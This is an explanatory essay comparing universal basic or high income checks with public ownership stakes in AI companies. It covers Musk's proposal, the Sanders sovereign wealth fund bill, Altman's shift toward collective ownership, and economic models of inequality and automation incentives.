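Alaska's dividend is the closest real example of a universal payment with no end date, but it is very small. Corinth and Mayhew cite one study that found almost no effect on work and another that found a modest reduction. Neither study can show what would happen if the dividend were 30 times larger.

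The pilots and lotteries also took place in economies with plenty of jobs, which matters for Reason's warning that universal checks would lead people to stay home instead of moving into new work. The warning is strongest while AI is replacing some jobs and creating others, because every worker who leaves early reduces output. If machines could do nearly everything, output would barely fall when people stopped working. A high income would therefore be riskiest during the transition, when people who lose their jobs would first need it, and safest once jobs had disappeared.

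### Lost purpose and work as a hobby

PJ Media accepts that machines could end material scarcity but argues that checks would leave people without purpose. It says that people want structure and want to feel needed, and that money without effort leads to boredom and anxiety about status. Amodei also considers meaning and purpose ultimately more important than money, but he does not think policy can provide them directly. He wants income support to give society time to work out what people should do.

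PJ Media overstates the evidence when it says that pilots, including Stockton's, reliably reduce participation in work. In Stockton, the share of recipients with jobs rose compared with the control group. The OpenResearch results fit PJ Media's argument more closely, since recipients felt better in the first year but the improvement had disappeared by the second. Most people in these pilots who had jobs kept them, so the results do not show how people would feel if nobody needed their work.

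Musk answers that people could still work if they wanted to. He predicted in 2024 that jobs would become "kinda like a hobby", and in July 2026 he told The Economist that work would be "optional".

A hobby can replace some of what a job provides. A retired carpenter who builds chairs for his grandchildren still has a skill, a routine and something to show for his day. A nurse might find it harder to turn her job into a hobby. If robots gave better care, she could volunteer at the hospital, but patients would no longer depend on her. Musk's answer works better for people who enjoy the activity itself than for those who want to be needed.

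The loss of purpose would come mainly from losing the job, though, and withholding the check would not give the nurse her patients back. The objection applies to the check only when the money leads people to leave work that others still need. The government could also spend some of the money on jobs where human contact matters, such as visiting people who live alone, but Musk has not proposed this.

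### If money stops mattering

In June 2026, Musk told Peter Diamandis that machines would make so much that "they'll run out of things to do for humans". Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future* that Musk expected money to lose relevance "at some point", without giving a date. In July, he told The Economist that money would be irrelevant in a decade, or around 2036. In the same interview, he said governments should send people checks.

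Both statements can be true only if the checks are temporary. Suppose Congress started them in 2028 and a 40-year-old programmer permanently lost her job that year. She would live on the checks for eight years, until she was 48, and after that she could have whatever she needed without paying. The checks would be less permanent than an ordinary UBI, which has no planned end.

Musk's timetable is doubtful, because very low prices do not make money irrelevant. If every price fell by 99 percent, people would still have to choose what to buy. Money would stop mattering only for things that were free. Even then, people would need a way to decide who got the apartments beside Central Park, and those with money would probably offer to pay for them.

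Knight quotes Musk's prediction that poverty will disappear, leaving "no need to save money". A worker who stopped saving because of it would depend entirely on the checks if abundance came late. If Musk was wrong and the law expired in 2036, she would lose her income after years without wages or savings. Congress could protect her by giving the checks no end date. If Musk turned out to be right about money, people could already get for free anything the extra checks would buy.

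## A government check or an ownership share

Even a check with no end date could stop, because a later Congress could repeal the law. In June 2026, politicians on the left and the right discussed giving the public part ownership of the companies that own the machines, as another way to support people who might lose wages to AI.

### What each one entitles people to

Universal high income and UBI are both government checks, which the government can reconsider every year. Someone who gets $100,000 a year from the Treasury owns no more of a robot factory than someone who gets $15,000. The main alternative is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital instead of a cash transfer, and so a share of what the machines earn.

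An ownership share carries more market risk than a government check but less political risk. If AI companies' profits doubled, a shareholder would normally become richer without any vote in Congress, while a person living on checks would get a raise only if the law provided one. If the companies failed, the shareholder would lose money, but the checks might continue.

Some plans that promise ownership still pay people by check:

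| Arrangement | Who holds the shares | Who decides the yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's federal checks | Private investors | Congress |
| Alaska's oil fund | The state | State lawmakers and the governor |
| Sanders's proposed AI fund | A federal fund | Congress |
| AI shares in children's own accounts | Each child | Company boards, through dividends |

Alaskans own the state's oil fund together, but each receives a dividend check and cannot sell their part of the fund. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must appropriate money for the dividend each year, as it does for other spending. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 but only $1,000 in 2025, when the fund held more than $89 billion.

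### Vance, Sanders and Musk in June 2026

At the start of June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies. A few days later, President Trump told reporters that a smaller public stake would be "a partnership with the American public" and would "make 'em rich", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). The government had already taken a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

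Vice President JD Vance said in a podcast interview that Trump was receptive to partial stakes in large AI companies, as a kind of sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). According to Digital Today, Vance argued that AI companies might create several trillion dollars of value over 10 to 20 years and that it would be hard to spread enough of it to workers through tax policy alone. He also objected to taxing the rich to pay the poor because he said it makes the poor dependent on the rich, according to a Chinese summary of his remarks, 新浪网's *美国副总统万斯主张以主权财富基金入股AI企业* (2026). He wanted workers to own a share and have a seat at the bargaining table. His objection applies to Musk's checks as much as to an ordinary UBI.

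In June, Musk replied on X that it would be better to send people money straight from the Treasury. The American Bazaar says the reply was part of a discussion of government oversight of AI, so he may not have been answering Vance or Sanders directly. But "better" implies a comparison, and public stakes were the main alternative in the news. His only stated argument was that AI would produce enough to prevent inflation, which is a defense of the checks but not a reason to prefer them to shares. He also had a personal interest, since Sanders had named xAI among the companies that would have to hand over stock.

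Nothing in this reply supports a report that Musk would tax AI profits to pay for the checks, and in July he still proposed to create the money. He also doesn't seem to oppose wider ownership in itself, since he later pledged SpaceX shares to American children.

The White House had not settled on a plan either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into "Trump accounts", investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*. Children would own the shares under Bessent's plan, whereas Lutnick's fund would let later governments decide what anyone received. Trump was still undecided in the fall. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he told TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take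 a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### What the Sanders bill would do

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. The bill would require any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI or advanced robotics to issue new shares to the government until the government held half of all shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor's 10 percent stake would fall to 5 percent. If the company issued more shares later, it would have to issue an equal number to the government. The American Action Forum points out that the bill would also override company rules that require a board or shareholder vote.

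In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues for taking shares rather than taxing profits, calling the stock "far more valuable". OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money in June, so a profits tax would have raised nothing from them, but their shares already had a high price because investors expected future profits.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. Paying out 5 percent each year would provide $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person. The release says this "could" provide direct payments, but the bill doesn't guarantee them. It only authorizes Congress to appropriate the money, and it also lets Congress spend it on health care, education or housing "in such manner as Congress may provide". Congress could spend the whole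 amount on hospitals and make no direct payments, or it could appropriate nothing.

The bill is also unclear about where the cash would come from. It bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares. If the companies paid dividends worth 1 percent of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $200 per person. The managers could choose to sell shares to raise the rest, but that would shrink the public's stake.

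Even $1,000 a year is far from a high income. At a 5 percent annual payout, $15,000 per person would require a fund of about $102 trillion, 15 times the estimate, and $50,000 would require $340 trillion. The voluntary stakes that Trump discussed would pay much less. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. That is about $176 per American, which would pay about $9 a year at the same rate.

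The bill lists Musk among the industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund and quotes his April post as evidence. In that post, Musk recommends federal checks and doesn't mention a fund. OpenAI and Anthropic, the other two on the list, had proposed public funds, but neither had proposed a 50 percent tax. The bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50 lists no later action.

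### Sam Altman's change of mind

Sam Altman, who helped pay for the OpenResearch trial, has also long been interested in ownership shares. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed that large companies give 2.5 percent of their value in stock each year to a fund for all adult citizens. In 2024 he suggested that people might receive a share of an AI model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate.

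If people received computing power as income, a programmer could use her portion to build something, but a retired bus driver would probably sell his to pay the rent. If millions of people sold at once, the price would fall, and so would his income. Income from a share in the company that owned the computers would depend less on the price of one product.

By April 2026, Altman had turned away from UBI and told The Atlantic he favored "collective ownership," Fortune reported. OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" the same month. The fund would invest in leading AI developers and companies that use AI, and could distribute the returns to households, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI would donate some of its equity. The amount was undecided, but Fortune (2026) cites industry estimates of 1 to 5 percent.

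In June he asked to meet Sanders and told him that he also wanted the public to own equity in AI companies but could not support 50 percent. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) bases its account of the meeting on people who knew what was said.

Altman says he wants Americans to share in AI's gains, but a public stake could also help OpenAI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that he wants Trump's friendship or government contracts. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. These guesses about motive would not make the shares worth less to the people who received them, but they are a reason to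 look closely at what OpenAI gets in return.

### Whether a government could withhold the money

The cryptocurrency founder Richard Heart and the conservative writer Justin Haskins object that a government could withhold the checks for political reasons. A president might try to stop payments to people who had joined a protest. Losing the checks would be a much greater threat to someone with no other income. A worker who earns $50,000 could manage without a $15,000 UBI, but a former programmer who lived entirely on Universal High Income checks could lose her home within months.

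Judging by existing benefits, a well-written law could prevent much of this. Social Security pays retired Americans according to a formula, and Congress doesn't vote on the money each year. An official who stopped a critic's pension would be breaking the law, and the critic could sue. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that even welfare recipients must get a hearing before officials cut off their benefits. A universal payment would be easier to protect than welfare because it would have fewer conditions for officials to misuse.

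The law gives people much less protection from Congress itself. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that workers have no contractual right to Social Security, so Congress can change the benefits. If Congress does nothing, retirement benefits still face a cut of about 24 percent in 2032, when the program's reserves run out. Nearly every voter would resist a cut to a universal check, but they might have to accept one if the government ran short of money.

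Shares have stronger legal protection than government checks because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. But owners of AI shares still depend on Congress, because the amendment does not require the government to compensate people for taxes, and the Sanders bill would use a tax to halve existing investors' stakes.

A public fund would bring its own political risks. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them," he writes, as quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. If a safety agency wanted to delay a new AI model and the delay would reduce next year's dividend, voters who relied on the dividend might press the agency to approve the model.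 DeHaven also points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the government already owned or controlled, so they did not have to take shares from private investors.

Sanders wants the fund to influence the companies. Seven commissioners would vote its shares and appoint directors, who could put worker welfare, public safety and other public goals ahead of the company's financial interests. Those directors could block a dangerous product, but they could also reduce the profits meant to pay the dividend. A commission with different members might use the same votes to favor a political ally. As safeguards, the bill would allow no more than four commissioners from one party, bar commissioners from owning AI shares, and require the commission to publish its votes.

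### Who would own the machines

Even a check that nobody could withhold would not change who owns the machines. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite Gini coefficients from Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel on how concentrated ownership is in the United States. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies.

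Wages spread income fairly widely because each person has only their own labor to sell, whereas one person can inherit or accumulate any amount of capital. If machines replace workers instead of helping them, as Trammell and Patel expect, income will increasingly go to the people who own the machines. Workers would lose bargaining power as well as pay, because a strike can't hurt a company that doesn't need workers. They could still vote, but the owners would have far more money to spend on lobbying.

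Trammell and Patel think taxes on capital may be the only way to limit inequality if automation is widespread. Such taxes could pay for checks without everyone having to own shares, but the government would have to be able to collect them. Capital is easier to move abroad than labor, so they expect that many countries would have to cooperate.

### Basic income and basic capital in one model

Growiec and colleagues compare UBI with universal basic capital in a simple model of the economy. Production needs physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and it needs thinking, which people or AI can supply. Under partial automation, people still have to do some essential tasks. Under full automation, AI can do all of them.

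With partial automation, wages remain a lasting share of national income because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. Spreading capital more evenly reduces inequality, but a surgeon still earns more than a cleaner. With full automation, physical capital becomes the bottleneck and its share of income approaches 100 percent. The distribution of income then depends almost entirely on who owns the capital and how heavily the government taxes it.

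A government check can match an ownership share in this model, but only under certain conditions. Suppose robots do all the work for ten people and earn $1 million a year, and one of the ten owns them all. The government could give everyone an equal share in half the robots, or it could tax half of the owner's robot income and pay it out equally. Either way, each person gets $50,000, which brings the owner's total to $550,000.

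If the robots' earnings rise to $10 million, the shares pay $500,000 each. The checks do too if the law devotes half of robot income to them. If the law instead fixes each check at $50,000, nine people still get $50,000 each and the owner has $9.55 million. Growiec and colleagues therefore want any UBI to rise with capital income. They speculate that owners would lobby for it to rise more slowly. Owners would also have a reason to hide income from the tax or move their capital abroad.

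The shares' value would rise automatically with the robots' earnings, but people must not be able to sell them. If they could, people who needed money quickly would sell to wealthier people, and ownership would become concentrated again. A share would therefore be more like a right to a dividend for life than ordinary stock.

Whether an equal payment reduces inequality depends on the measure. Growiec and colleagues calculate that it has no effect until the government taxes someone to fund it, because the gap in dollars stays the same. But the ratio between incomes falls. If two people have $20,000 and $100,000, the richer one has five times as much. A payment of $15,000 to each reduces the ratio to 3.3, and $50,000 reduces it to 2.1. By that measure, a high income reduces inequality more than a basic one at first.

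Over time, the rule for raising the payment matters more than its starting size. A $15,000 check that grew with the economy would overtake a fixed $50,000 check after 29 years of 4.3 percent growth, or after five years of the 26 percent growth needed for the economy to expand a hundredfold in 20 years. Musk has not said how his checks would rise.

The model shows the direction of these effects, but not their size in dollars. It leaves out firms' market power and how people choose between saving and spending. It also assumes that AI stays under human control.

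### Why a bigger check would not slow automation

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask how payments would affect a firm's decision to replace its workers. A firm that automates a job keeps all the savings. The laid-off worker then spends less, but most of that loss falls on other firms. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for firms as a group.

In the model, identical firms compete in one industry, and each new task is harder to automate than the last. A firm acting alone chooses

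share of tasks automated = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k.

Here s is the saving per task, ℓ is the spending the industry loses when AI replaces a worker, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. If the firms could agree on the level of automation that maximized their joint profits, they would account for the whole loss ℓ and choose (s − ℓ) ÷ k.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, AI costs 30 cents for each dollar of wages it replaces, so s is 0.70. Laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay, and people spend half of their wages on the industry's products, so ℓ is 0.35. There are seven firms, and k is 1. Each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although 35 percent would be best for all seven. If each firm automated 35 percent, workers' total income would fall to 76 percent of its original level instead of 55 percent, and automation would add about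 four times as much to the firms' profits.

The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example.

| Policy | Tasks firms automate | Level that maximizes joint profits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| UBI of any size | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits, paid out equally | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Tax of 30 cents per dollar of wages replaced | 35% | 35% |

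In the model, UBI raises living standards but doesn't change how much firms automate. Everyone gets the check whether or not a firm replaces its workers, so the check raises the firm's sales by the same amount either way and doesn't affect its reason to automate. This is as true of a $100,000 check as of a $15,000 one. Giving workers shares reduces automation slightly because they spend some of the profits on the industry's products. But even if workers received all the profits, firms would still automate far more than the joint optimum. Only the tax on automation makes each firm pay for the sales other firms lose when it automates.

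A larger check could make the problem worse in two ways. It would raise profits and attract new firms, so each firm would bear a smaller part of the lost spending. With 14 firms, the share of automated tasks rises from 65 to 67.5 percent, and it cannot exceed 70 percent however many firms enter. A high income might also lead people to demand better pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not connect UBI to wages, but in their formula a 10 percent rise in pay increases the share to about 75 percent.

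These results depend on displaced workers losing income. If they soon found better-paid jobs, their spending would rise and firms would automate too little. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry and that automation cuts costs without increasing output, but Musk expects an enormous increase in output. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model to include higher AI productivity, the gap widens, because each firm automates partly to take customers from the others.

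The size of the payment would matter if only displaced workers received it. Such a benefit replaces lost wages, so ℓ gets smaller as the benefit rises. If it replaced all of a worker's lost pay, ℓ would be zero, and each firm's own choice would also be the best one for the industry, which is 70 percent in the example. The model does not count the taxes needed to pay for the benefit. Musk's April proposal would have this effect only if the news reports that it is limited to displaced workers are right.
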